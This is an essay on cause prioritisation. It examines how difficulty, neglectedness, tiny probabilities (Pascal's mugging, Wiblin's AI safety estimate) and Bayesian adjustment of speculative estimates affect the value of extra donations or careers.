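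Sometimes people know the whole cost, and it rises in proportion to the work done. Kwa's example was a huge pile of rubbish in a backyard. Suppose that haulage costs $50 a tonne. A pile of 100 tonnes costs $5,000 to clear and a pile of 1,000 tonnes costs $50,000. If clearing either yard is worth the same to its owner, $500 buys 10 per cent of the smaller job and 1 per cent of the larger. Here difficulty counts in full: ten times the difficulty means a tenth of the value per dollar. Past spending makes no difference, because the tenth lorry takes away as much as the first did. (A commenter pointed out that only so many lorries fit in a backyard, so the pattern holds only up to a point.)

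But suppose each tonne removed does the same good, whether or not the rest of the pile ever goes. Then $500 does as much good in either yard, and the size of the larger pile is no reason to avoid working on it. Distributing bednets against malaria is roughly like this. Cotton-Barratt described it as scaling up something whose cost-effectiveness people approximately know. Nets alone may never end malaria, but that is a poor reason not to buy one, since a net protects the people who sleep under it either way. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) claims more generally that returns fall less steeply than people often think.

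### Yudkowsky's logistic curve

Some projects face so many obstacles that removing one barely helps. Eliezer Yudkowsky described such a project in a 2017 dialogue for MIRI, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*. In it, Amber has invested in a company that has raised $100 million to build drones that will buy and sell goods in poor countries. The company plans to think about security once it has a working prototype, and its head, Mr Topaz, dismisses the idea that anyone might trick the drones into giving money away. Amber asks Coral, a security expert, to advise him. Amber argues that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 per cent would be very valuable.

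Coral replies that progress is measured in "multiplicative odds", so effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1, very tactful advice might make him five times as likely to succeed and bring the odds to 200,000 to 1, but his chance would still be 0.0 per cent to one decimal place. If the project had a 15 per cent chance, it could make a lot of sense to look for ways to raise that to 30 or 80 per cent.

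The dialogue contains no formula, but one follows from Coral's claim. Let q be the present chance of success. The odds in favour are q/(1 − q), and the log-odds, L, are the natural logarithm of that. If each unit of effort adds a fixed amount to L, it multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Solving for q gives q = 1/(1 + e^(−L)), an S-shaped curve known as the logistic curve, and its slope is:

change in q per unit of log-odds = q × (1 − q)

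The slope is 0.25 when q is 50 per cent and 0.0099, about 25 times smaller, when q is 1 per cent. When q is one in a million, the slope is 250,000 times smaller than at 50 per cent. The table shows the effect of an effort that doubles the odds.

| Chance before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0002% | 0.0001 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 15% | 26.1% | 11.1 |
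| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

If this model is a reason to put aside hopeless projects, it is also a reason to put aside projects that are very likely to succeed, because extra help achieves just as little there. The donor's budget also matters. Suppose that each $10 million doubles the odds of success for a project that starts with a 1 per cent chance. The first $10 million adds about 0.1 percentage points per million. Raising the chance to 50 per cent takes about $66 million, which adds an average of 0.74 points per million. A donor with $10 million might therefore reasonably put aside a project that a donor with $66 million should consider.

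This model and the logarithmic one give different results because they describe different reasons for a low chance of success. In the logarithmic model, success depends on reaching a single unknown threshold, and each doubling within the plausible range is equally likely to reach it. Coral's estimate is low because she knows a good deal about the company. Topaz doesn't worry about security, is in a hurry to beat his competitors, and would resent anyone who told him what he lacked. Fixing one of these problems would leave the others. If a project depends on seven independent conditions, each with an even chance, its overall chance is 0.8 per cent. Securing one condition raises that to only 1.6 per cent, but securing the last one when the other six are already in place adds 50 percentage points.

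The models can even describe the same beliefs. Suppose each doubling of a planned budget adds a fixed amount to the log-odds that the budget will be enough. On a log scale, the distribution of possible difficulties is then a smooth hump like the one Cotton-Barratt expected, with height proportional to q(1 − q), where q is the probability that the budget will be enough. When q is between 25 and 75 per cent, the height is at least three-quarters of its peak, so a flat distribution is a good approximation and returns are nearly logarithmic. When q is 1 per cent, the project is far out in the tail, where the flat approximation is badly wrong.

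A donor can start to judge which model fits by looking at what the project needs to succeed. The logarithmic model is more plausible if any one of several routes would do, and the logistic model if the project must meet many requirements at once. A track record would be better evidence. A funder could give the same help to a random selection of weak and strong projects and compare them with similar projects that got none. If help raises the success rate of weak projects from 1 to 2 per cent and that of strong ones from 30 to 46 per cent, it roughly doubles the odds for both, which fits the logistic model. A rise of 5 percentage points for both would not fit it. At success rates as low as 1 per cent, the funder would need thousands of projects to see the difference, and hardly any field has that many.

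Most of the pessimism comes from confidence in the starting odds. In the comments on *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, one reader doubted that a good security expert would ever quote odds of 1,000,000 to 1, and asked whether Coral thought she could make a million such predictions and be wrong only once. The reader mentioned PayPal, which succeeded largely by fighting fraud, though its founders hadn't known at the start that they would have to.

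This objection makes a large difference to the result. Suppose Coral allows a 1 per cent chance that she has misjudged the company and that its real chance of success is 15 per cent. Her advice, which improves the odds fivefold, would then raise that chance to 47 per cent. Averaged over both possibilities, her advice adds about 0.32 percentage points to the company's chance of success, roughly 800 times as much as if she were certain of her original odds.

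Doubting a model is different from ignoring it. Amber proposes to assume that everything Coral has told her is false, since she can only win if it is. Coral answers that people who do this more than once end up planning for a world that almost certainly doesn't exist. It is reasonable to give a 1 per cent chance to Coral being wrong, but not to act as if she certainly is. Secure drones can also remain a realistic goal even if one company has no hope of making them. Coral suggests that Amber could back a different company led by someone with the right skills, although she expects Amber and her fellow investors to have trouble recognising such a person.

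### Does neglect show that a problem is hopeless?

In the three-factor framework, getting almost no money counts in a problem's favour, but it may also be a warning sign. As the 2010 LessWrong exchange brought out, people may ignore a risk because nothing can be done about it, or only because it has no smaller, more familiar version. A donor needs to know how likely people would be to neglect the risk in each case.

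Suppose a donor initially thinks a neglected problem is as likely to be hopeless as promising. If informed people have a strong incentive to work on it, they might leave a hopeless problem unfunded 95 per cent of the time but a promising one only 10 per cent of the time. The lack of funding would then lower the chance that the problem is promising from 50 per cent to just under 10. If instead nobody would gain much by solving it, even promising problems might go unfunded 90 per cent of the time, and that chance would fall only to 49 per cent.

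There was a strong incentive to solve Hamming's three problems. Bell Labs was full of able physicists and the rewards for success were immense, but nobody tried. The incentive is weaker when a problem's victims are poor or not yet born, because they can't pay anyone to solve it. A new problem may also lack funding only because nobody has had time to respond. For example, the lack of money for a vaccine in the first weeks of COVID was not evidence that a vaccine was impossible.

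Even experts may neglect a problem for reasons that have little to do with its prospects. Hamming complained that the average scientist spends almost all his time on safe, routine work that he doesn't expect to be important. If so, the fact that few scientists work on a risky problem is weaker evidence of poor prospects than it seems. A donor can learn more by finding out whether anyone competent has examined the problem and why they left it.

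Even when neglect is strong evidence that a problem is unpromising, the higher value of extra money for a neglected problem may outweigh that evidence. In the example with the strong incentive, the chance that the problem is promising fell about fivefold. If returns are logarithmic and the problem has a hundredth of its rival's funding, extra money is still about twenty times as valuable as it would be at the rival's level of funding.

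That proviso often fails when funding is close to zero. One person who commented on Kwa's argument had studied adaptation to extreme heat for a competition to find promising new causes, and couldn't find any organisations working on it to give to. The barrier might also be legal. Rules on foreign funding could make it impossible to spend money on even a brilliant plan to reduce air pollution in China. The commenter granted that a donor with enough time can pay people to start organisations, but thought it an open question how far money alone could do this. The lack of any recipient is enough reason for someone who wants to give $1,000 this year to put the problem aside, but for a foundation that can pay founders for five years, it only adds a start-up cost.

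### Halstead's objection to the definition of tractability

A donor who treats neglect as a bad sign has to lower their estimate of some other factor, most obviously tractability. John Halstead, who worked with the research team at Founders Pledge, which advises donors, argued that the usual definition of tractability makes this needlessly hard to think about.

Halstead objected that people use the three-factor framework when they can't estimate the value of an extra dollar, but on the usual definition, anyone who can fill in all three factors already knows that value. Looser definitions of tractability, such as how easy it is to make progress, do no better. If they mean progress per dollar, neglectedness adds nothing.

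Halstead preferred to define tractability as the share of a problem solved per extra dollar, rather than per percentage increase in resources. Under this definition, tractability depends partly on neglectedness, and also on factors such as political opposition, the incentives to solve the problem and the amount of coordination a solution needs. A donor would first compare problems by the ratio of their scale to the resources they already receive, then judge whether the other factors are strong enough to reverse the order. Halstead acknowledged that this method assumes diminishing returns and gives only a rough ranking.

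Another contributor objected to the ratio. If helping one poor person who receives no aid counts as a cause, that cause is completely neglected and its ratio is infinite, yet helping this person does no more good than helping the next. Halstead replied that this was an edge case and that other useful measures also break down at zero. That is fair for comparing malaria with diabetes, but new and speculative causes often receive close to nothing, so a donor should be wary of using the ratio for them.

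Where possible, Halstead would skip the factors and estimate the value of extra money directly. He cited the development economist Lant Pritchett, who put the cost of all the world's economists over 50 years at about $300 billion and the extra output from China's change of economic strategy at $14 trillion. If economists had only raised the probability of that change by 4 percentage points, they would have returned about $1.87 per dollar, slightly more than the $1.72 Pritchett gave for a well-regarded programme of direct aid. This estimate doesn't require a figure for how hard it is to end poverty or how neglected the problem is, but judging those 4 points is no easier than judging tractability.

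One reader defended the usual definition on practical grounds. The reader could hardly say what an extra $1,000 would do for research on making AI safe, but felt more able to guess how good a solution would be, how much people were spending, and what 10 per cent more would achieve. Someone else replied that both methods rest on the same guess about how much money a solution would take. Splitting up an estimate is still worthwhile because it can make a bad guess easier to spot. Halstead's objection still matters for the argument from difficulty, because people can easily count the same fact twice. If a donor calls a crowded field intractable because another dollar would achieve little there, and then marks it down again for not being neglected, the donor has counted the crowding twice.

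### A checklist

Even if a problem fits the left-hand column of every row below, working on it can still be an excellent use of money. A match in the right-hand column is a reason to expect little from the next dollar spent on the problem, and in the first three rows it is often enough to put the problem aside.

| Hard | Hard in a way that lowers marginal value |
|---|---|
| People have tried for a long time and failed | A well-tested law or a proof rules success out |
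| The methods that people have are weak | Nobody can name a next step that might work |
| The work might take a million times present resources, or only twice as much | There are good grounds for ruling out every affordable solution |
| The total bill is large, but others will pay the known part or each step does good by itself | The money does nothing until someone meets a large fixed cost, and nobody is likely to |
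| Any one of several routes would be enough | Many conditions must hold together, and most of them don't |
| Funding is low because the problem is new or its victims can't pay | Informed people with strong reasons to solve it have looked and declined |

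## Is a small chance of making a difference a reason to ignore an option?

If the stakes are large enough, extra work on a hard problem can have a high expected value even if it will almost certainly change nothing. Some people think that a sufficiently small chance shouldn't count at all, whatever the stakes, and they usually argue for this with a story about a mugger.

### The mugger's offer

In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents 7.6 trillion threes tall, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger.

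The stranger is surely lying, but an expected-value calculation needs a probability that he isn't. Yudkowsky considered a formal version of Occam's razor, which makes a claim less probable the longer its shortest full description is. 3^^^^3 has a short description, so the size of the threat can grow much faster than its probability shrinks. Multiplying 3^^^^3 by a probability with millions of zeros after the decimal point would still give an enormous number.

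The name comes from Blaise Pascal's argument that a chance of eternal happiness makes it worth believing in God. A common reply is that other possible gods might reward the opposite behaviour, so the infinite rewards cancel out. One reader thought the stranger's threat cancelled out too, since refusing him might just as easily save the people. Another answered that people keep their word more often than chance, and that with so many lives at stake, even a slight difference in likelihood stops the two possibilities from cancelling out.

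Yudkowsky had no solution, but he would rather doubt his grasp of rationality than pay the mugger. He considered giving a lower probability to hypotheses that take a lot of computing to simulate. This would solve the mugging problem, but it would also favour the hypothesis that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom needed much smaller numbers. In a dialogue by Bostrom (2009), *Pascal's mugging*, the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers Pascal a reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today. Pascal gives him perhaps a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying back ten times the contents, but a much lower chance of paying back 2,000 times, because he doubts the man has that much money. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. Pascal puts the chance that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at one in 10 quadrillion (10^-16). The wallet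 is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10^18) extra happy days:

expected gain = 10^-16 × 10^18 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal sees no flaw in this and hands over the wallet.

Pascal arguably went wrong when he gave the mugger's promises the same probability whatever their size. He had been more careful when the offer was money. If a promise a hundred times larger were always at least a hundred times less likely to be kept, the mugger could gain nothing by raising his offer. But it is hard to show that probabilities fall that fast, which is why the problem persists.

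### A high risk doesn't answer the objection

People often call AI safety research a Pascal's mugging. Others reply that it can't be one, because the risk of an AI catastrophe is high. In 2026 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that both sides were wrong.

In his example, God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads and to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley says he will make it land heads in exchange for a passer-by's wallet. The passer-by thinks there is a one in a bajillion chance that the stranger can do this, but the stranger points out that the coin will settle the fate of 10 bajillion people. When the passer-by objects that this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger says it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50 per cent.

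That reply is no reason to hand over a wallet. The 50 per cent is the probability of disaster, which is almost exactly the same whether or not the owner pays. The relevant figure is the chance of making a difference, meaning the probability that one's contribution turns a bad outcome into a good one. The example doesn't depend on God. As someone pointed out in the discussion, it would still be a mugging if an asteroid had an even chance of hitting the Earth and the stranger offered to stop it.

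Thornley thought that work on AI safety does have a high enough chance of making a difference. He argued that his readers were at most about four degrees of separation from presidents and the heads of AI companies, so their chances were far better than one in a bajillion. But that is a very low bar, and we can't tell from degrees of separation whether the chance is one in 10,000 or one in 10 billion.

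One commenter noted that the stranger in the alley will either help or do nothing, whereas work on AI safety could also cause the catastrophe. Many people in the field think some respected projects raise the risk, though they disagree about which. Thornley agreed that anyone entering the field should count the chance of causing disaster as well as the chance of preventing it. If a career has a 5 in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 4 in 100,000 chance of causing one, it reduces the risk by only 1 in 100,000, and that reduction must be weighed against the career's drawbacks.

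Another commenter defended the reply that Thornley had criticised, arguing that people who say the risk is high are often discussing what governments should do, and assume that a government could reduce it a lot. Thornley accepted this assumption for governments, but thought it far too doubtful to leave unstated when one person is choosing a career.

A third commenter argued that small chances matter when enough of them add up. Suppose that 10,000 people could each lower the risk of disaster by a thousandth of a percentage point. If they all ignored a chance that small, they would give up a reduction of 10 percentage points. The mugger's victims can't combine their chances like this, because every payment depends on whether the same man can do magic, so giving him 10,000 wallets is hardly more likely to work than giving him one.

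### Wiblin's calculation

Robert Wiblin, who later hosted the 80,000 Hours podcast, tried to put a number on the chance of making a difference in 2015. He offered these as beliefs that someone working on AI safety might hold:

- There is a 10 per cent chance that people will create a superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) within 100 years.
- There is a 30 per cent chance that the safety problem can be solved if people work on it harder and earlier.
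- Five suitable people who started now and continued for their whole working lives would raise the chance of a solution by a hundredth of that, or 0.3 percentage points.

The team's chance of making a difference is then 10 per cent of 0.3 per cent, or 0.03 per cent. Each member's share is 0.006 per cent, about 1 in 16,700.

This calculation doesn't depend on an astronomical payoff. Even if success saved only a million lives, far fewer than would be lost in an existential catastrophe, each member would save 60 lives on average.

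The third figure isn't especially hopeful. Wiblin said five people would increase the effort then going into the problem by 20 per cent, which implies that about 25 people were already working on it. A 20 per cent increase is roughly a quarter of a doubling, so under logarithmic returns he was assuming about 1.1 percentage points per doubling, which is near the bottom of the range Kwa thought plausible for most problems.

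But the result depends on the size of the field. If 250 people were already working in it, five more would add only 2 per cent. At the same return per doubling, each member's chance would fall to about 1 in 150,000. AI safety research has grown far beyond 25 people, so Wiblin's 0.006 per cent illustrates how someone could reason in 2015 and is not a current estimate.

Wiblin thought it was completely reasonable to argue that his numbers were far too optimistic, that it was unclear whether early work would help or harm, or that it was better to wait. He objected only to people who dismissed the work as a Pascal's mugging without making any of these arguments.

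Some arguments for reducing existential risk resemble a mugging. Scott Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) discusses one of Bostrom's, which starts from an estimate that the future could contain 10^52 lives of a century each. Even if that estimate has only a 1 per cent chance of being right, lowering the risk of extinction by 10^-20 would be worth far more than a billion lives. The journalist Dylan Matthews objected that nobody can tell whether a $1,000 donation lowers the risk by 10^-17, which would make it superb, or by 10^-66, which would make it almost worthless.

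Alexander replied that 10^-66 isn't a believable number. By his estimate, it is about a tenth of the chance that a person wins the lottery twice, an American presidential election between two named candidates ends in a tie, and just afterwards a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb all hit that person in quick succession. His reply shows how easily people write down absurdly small probabilities, but the true figure could still be far from Wiblin's, because even 10^-20 is far larger than 10^-66.

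In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) turned this kind of reasoning into a new version of Pascal's mugging. A stranger in a pub argues for a free pint by appealing to plausible facts about the long-term future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it. Yudkowsky himself has said that people working on existential risk shouldn't argue from tiny chances of huge effects, because they have options with at least a moderate chance of working.

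### Votes, seat belts and cancer research

Wiblin compared his case to voting and to research on malaria, where one person also has a low but real chance of changing the result. The Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Pascal's mugging* also makes the comparison with voting, and adds that people sometimes misuse the term for any high-stakes case, even when the probability isn't small.

Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate would make each of 300 million people $100 better off. The vote is then worth an average of $3,000 to the population as a whole. Few people would call this a Pascal's mugging, yet the chance is 600 times smaller than the one Wiblin gave each researcher.

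But voting might take an hour and a career takes about 80,000. Spread evenly over those hours, Wiblin's figure comes to about 1 in 1.3 billion per hour, or roughly 130 times lower than the voter's chance. One commenter asked Thornley how large a difference in probability should be before someone devotes a career to it, as opposed to taking easy precautions such as wearing a seat belt. The answer depends on the payoff and on what else the person could do with those years, as well as on the probability.

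*Some thoughts on fanaticism* disputes an argument by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who used helmets and seat belts to argue that acting on one-in-a-million odds isn't fanatical. The post agrees that wearing a seat belt isn't fanatical, but denies that this justifies arbitrary sacrifices for similar odds of a very large payoff. Someone who wears a seat belt on every journey also reduces a lifetime risk much larger than the risk on any one trip.

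Other commenters rejected the comparisons altogether. One argued that democracy works only if most people vote, so every voter helps maintain the system even when a single vote doesn't change the result. If people vote for that reason, we can learn little from their behaviour about how they treat small chances. Someone else replied that each vote also changes the totals politicians look at, so it has a tiny effect on a very large outcome.

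The commenter who rejected the voting comparison thought medical research was a poor comparison too. They argued that a cancer researcher has a decent chance of contributing to a real breakthrough, and that several such breakthroughs reduce the burden of disease every year, whereas in AI safety it is harder to make a difference and harder to know whether you have. This is a better objection, because a field with regular successes gives its members some way to estimate their chances. It is a reason to doubt Wiblin's figure of 0.006 per cent, but it doesn't show that such a chance would be too small to act on if the figure were right.

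### Where would a threshold go?

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends doing this however large the payoff, an approach now called Nicolausian discounting. He argues that in some situations, people who always maximise expected utility have a high probability of needlessly ending up "poor and on death's door".

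Monton's own threshold is about 5 × 10^-16, or one in 2 quadrillion. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, 2023) uses a threshold of 1 in 100,000 to illustrate its objections. The table also includes an example from Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation*, in which a donor can either save a thousand lives for certain or fund research on a mythical substance, with a 10^-18 chance of producing 10^27 happy lives.

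| Case | Chance | Threshold of 1 in 100,000 | Threshold of 5 × 10^-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiblin's team of five | 1 in 3,300 | Counts | Counts |
| One member of the team | 1 in 16,700 | Counts | Counts |
| One member, in a field of 250 | 1 in 150,000 | Ignored | Counts |
| The voter | 1 in 10 million | Ignored | Counts |
| Bostrom's mugger | 10^-16 | Ignored | Ignored |
| Barrett's speculative research | 10^-18 | Ignored | Ignored |

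Monton's threshold therefore gives no reason to ignore Wiblin's project, even in a much larger field. A threshold high enough to rule out the project would also rule out voting to influence the result. It would have odd implications for groups too. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, each of the five members of Wiblin's team could ignore the project, but the team as a whole could not.

Beckstead and Thomas identify a more basic problem. Ten happy years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below any threshold. If each way counts as a separate outcome, someone who ignores improbable outcomes will see no value in a 50 per cent chance of ten happy years. Beckstead and Thomas therefore reformulate the view as tail discounting, which ignores only the extremes. It ignores an outcome, except to break ties, if the chance of getting something at least that good, or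 at least that bad, is below the threshold.

Tail discounting still gives strange results near the threshold. It ranks creating 10^80 lives with a probability just below the threshold as no better than creating a single life with a probability just above it. And if the threshold is 0.00001, a sufficiently large prize with a probability of 0.000011 still ranks above any certain benefit, which is almost as reckless as having no threshold. A vague threshold might soften the problem. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise version of tail discounting leads either to verdicts much like the ones it was meant to avoid or to circular preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context doesn't help.

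It also matters whether the threshold applies to the probability of an outcome or to the chance of making a difference. In Thornley's example, heaven and hell each have a probability of about a half, so neither is an extreme outcome that tail discounting would ignore. The stranger's offer raises the chance of heaven very slightly, and with enough people at stake the owner should still pay. The owner can refuse only by applying the threshold to the chance that the payment makes a difference.

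Other proposals depend less on the size of the probability. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that evidence is often too coarse to support a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and that this can be a good reason to treat the probability as zero. That could affect Wiblin's estimate if nobody has evidence that can distinguish a gain of 0.3 percentage points from no gain. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* would let people ignore outlandish possibilities, such as a magic spell that saves a quadrillion people in another dimension. Wiblin's calculation includes nothing like a spell, but someone who thinks superintelligence is outlandish could apply the same idea to it.

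*Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* (2025) describes a proposal that starts from uncertainty about how much good the world will contain whatever one does. It requires people to prefer an option only if, for every level of total value, it offers at least as good a chance of reaching that level as the alternative. Enough background uncertainty can obscure a tiny chance of a huge payoff, so the rule no longer requires anyone to take the gamble. The threshold depends on the shape of the uncertainty, so there is no single figure to compare with Wiblin's.

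### The cost of refusing every long shot

Beckstead and Thomas begin their paper with a story in which God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives 10 years with a probability of 99.9 per cent. Each further trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a probability below 10^-21, and dies that night.

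Any theory about such choices has one of three unwelcome implications. If it is reckless, any certain good is worth giving up for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize. If it is timid, at some point in the series no increase in the prize makes up for a slightly lower probability. Otherwise, each ticket is better than the one before, but the last isn't better than the first.

Hayden Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues for nearly the same position that Beckstead and Thomas call reckless. In his main example, a donor can give $2,000 to a charity that will certainly save one person from malaria, or to research on computing with an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of leading to infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson grants that choosing the research seems wrong, but he distrusts intuitions about small probabilities. He cites evidence that jurors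 are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance.

His other arguments are about consistency. Suppose that no prize, however large, makes a tiny chance of winning it better than saving a thousand lives for certain. If a large enough prize would make that chance better than saving one life, multiplying every payoff by a thousand changes the ranking, which seems arbitrary when each life has the same value. If no prize would make that chance better than even the smallest certain benefit, there must be two almost identical probabilities where the most trivial prize at the higher one is better than any prize at the lower one.

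Some people who reject fanaticism think the value of the world levels off as more good things happen in it. If they are right, the best choice today could depend on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, even though nobody can now affect that. Beckstead and Thomas give a similar example, in which lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value if enough good things had happened in distant galaxies long ago.

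But Beckstead and Thomas show that recklessness has serious problems too. With a few weak assumptions, it leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite good. It can also imply that a gamble is better than each of its possible results. A reckless donor would not necessarily support AI safety or asteroid defence, since any scheme with some chance of an infinite reward would come first.

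Someone can act on a 0.006 per cent chance without settling this dispute. The devil's ticket reaches that probability after about 9,700 trades, and a person could accept those and refuse a later one. A low enough limit on value could still matter at Wiblin's figure. Suppose the same person could instead save 500 lives for certain by earning money and donating it. The research would then be better only if success were worth more than about 8.3 million lives saved. Preventing extinction easily exceeds that if every life counts equally, but it might not if the value of saving additional lives levels off early.

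### Risk aversion and the wish to make a difference

Risk aversion applies to chances of every size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists it as one of four major challenges to the standard theory of rational choice. A risk-averse person would rather save 10 lives for certain than take an even chance of saving 9 or 11.

In the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory, a person's attitude to risk affects how much weight they give each probability. For a gamble that pays off with probability p and otherwise gives nothing, a risk-averse person might use a weight of p². A 50 per cent chance then counts as 25 per cent, and a chance of 1 in 16,700 counts as about 1 in 280 million. This person would therefore value the work of Wiblin's researcher at only a 16,700th of its expected value.

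That calculation assumes the researcher is averse to the risk that their own work makes no difference. A researcher could instead be risk-averse about what happens to the world. If humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving and the research raises it to 90.006 per cent, the weight on survival rises from 0.81 to 0.810108. That gain of 0.000108 is nearly twice the unweighted gain of 0.00006. The weighting would reduce the gain if the chance of survival were below 50 per cent, but the reduction would approach a factor of 16,700 only if humanity had almost no chance of surviving. So risk aversion is a strong reason to avoid Wiblin's project only for people who mind the risk that their own work makes no difference.

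Many people do mind having only a small chance of making a difference. On Wiblin's figures, a researcher has a 99.994 per cent chance of spending a whole career without changing the outcome, while someone who pays for bednets can be fairly confident of having helped. Wanting that confidence is reasonable, but acting on it can mean that fewer people are helped. Suppose that 20,000 donors can each save 10 lives for certain or take an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of saving a million. If they all take the safe option, they save 200,000 people. If they all gamble, they save 2 million on average, with about an 86 per cent chance that at least one gamble succeeds.

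*Concerns with difference making risk aversion* warns that the alternatives have important problems of their own. If people care about the state of the world and put no limit on its value, they are again vulnerable to Pascal's mugging. If they set a limit, their choices can depend on things they can't change.

Wilkinson reports Monton's argument that people live only once and make too few decisions for long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason for caution about one's own welfare, but that the fate of the world depends on the choices of countless people, whose gambles can average out together. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, argues similarly that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer to maximise expected value consistently over a long series of decisions.

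This argument works best when the gambles are independent, as the 20,000 donors' are, but careers in AI safety depend on a shared uncertainty. On Wiblin's figures, there is a 90 per cent chance that no superintelligence appears within the century, in which case none of the researchers averts a catastrophe from one, however many there are. A donor who wants long shots to average out therefore has to spread them across different problems rather than fund more people to work on one.

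## Should estimates for speculative projects be marked down?

Wiblin's figure of 0.006 per cent was a guess, and a donor willing to fund projects that will probably fail still has to decide how far to trust such guesses. Arguments about small chances usually assume that the chance is known, but for most speculative projects nobody knows it, and an estimate may be wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand. Many donors therefore prefer projects with better evidence, even when the estimates for other projects are higher. A mathematical argument supports this preference, but the size of the markdown depends heavily on an assumption that is hard to check.

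### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, argued for marking down estimates for speculative projects in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He objected to donors who multiply a string of rough guesses together and act on the product. Suppose someone could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but makes a wild guess that $1,000 donated to medical research would save two lives. If they took both figures literally, they should let the child drown and donate the money, because two lives are more than one.

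Karnofsky's remedy was to combine each estimate with a prior, meaning what one would expect of such a project before seeing the estimate. BeerAdvocate, a beer review website, did something similar by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score of 3.66. Under this rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, while one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The second beer ranks higher because there is far more evidence that it is good.

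Charities don't come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the likely size of the error instead. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If project values and errors both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), then:

adjusted estimate = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the average value of such projects, s is the standard deviation of those values (a measure of how widely they vary), x is the estimate, and e is the standard deviation of its error. The result is an average of m and x that gives more weight to whichever is more certain.

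Suppose the average project does 1 unit of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone estimates that a new project does 100. If the error in that estimate has a standard deviation of 10, the estimate gets a weight of 1 in 101, and the adjusted figure is about 2. If the error has a standard deviation of 100, the adjusted figure is about 1.01, which is 1 per cent better than average.

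Karnofsky used the same formula against Pascal's mugger. He set the average value of an action at 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and assumed that the error in the mugger's claimed value, X, had a standard deviation as large as X itself. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), which falls from 0.5 when X is 1 to about 0.1 when X is 10 and about 0.01 when X is 100, so the mugger weakens his case by promising more. Karnofsky concluded that donors who simply cut a shaky estimate by 90 or 99 per cent may still be left with a figure that is far too high.

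### How widely do projects vary?

These dramatic results come largely from the normal prior. With an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a project worth 10 is nine standard deviations above average, which practically never happens under a normal distribution. The formula therefore treats an estimate of 100 as almost entirely error. Real projects vary much more. Carl Shulman pointed out that vaccination in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending in rich ones.

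Karnofsky said the formula could also be applied to logarithms, which suits values that differ by multiples. Suppose a typical project is worth 1, the estimate is again 100, and both project values and the estimate's error have a standard deviation of a factor of ten. The prior and the estimate then get equal weight, so the adjusted figure is 10, which is halfway between 1 and 100 on a logarithmic scale.

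The figure of 10 is a median. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky on LessWrong, points out that the expected value, or mean, is higher because it includes a small chance of a very large value. In this example the mean is about 38. But every other project's mean is also higher than its median. A project that nobody has evaluated has a median of 1 and a mean of about 14, so the estimate has raised the median tenfold but the mean less than threefold.

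The table shows how the median changes with the assumed spread of project values, keeping the estimate at 100 and its error at a factor of ten.

| One standard deviation in project values | Median after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| A factor of 2 | 1.5 |
| A factor of 3 | 2.3 |
| A factor of 10 | 10 |
| A factor of 100 | 40 |

The assumed spread also affects how cost-effective a typical charity appears. In the comments on Karnofsky's post, David Barry took an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, could save a life for about $100, and assumed that this described one of the best 5 per cent. If the middle 95 per cent of these charities span a 10,000-fold range of cost-effectiveness, a typical one needs about $4,500 to save a life. If they span a tenfold range, it needs about $260. Barry thought the wide range matched GiveWell's view and the narrow one Giving What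 We Can's. Two organisations could therefore accept the same $100 estimate and still differ seventeenfold in what they expect from a charity they know nothing else about.

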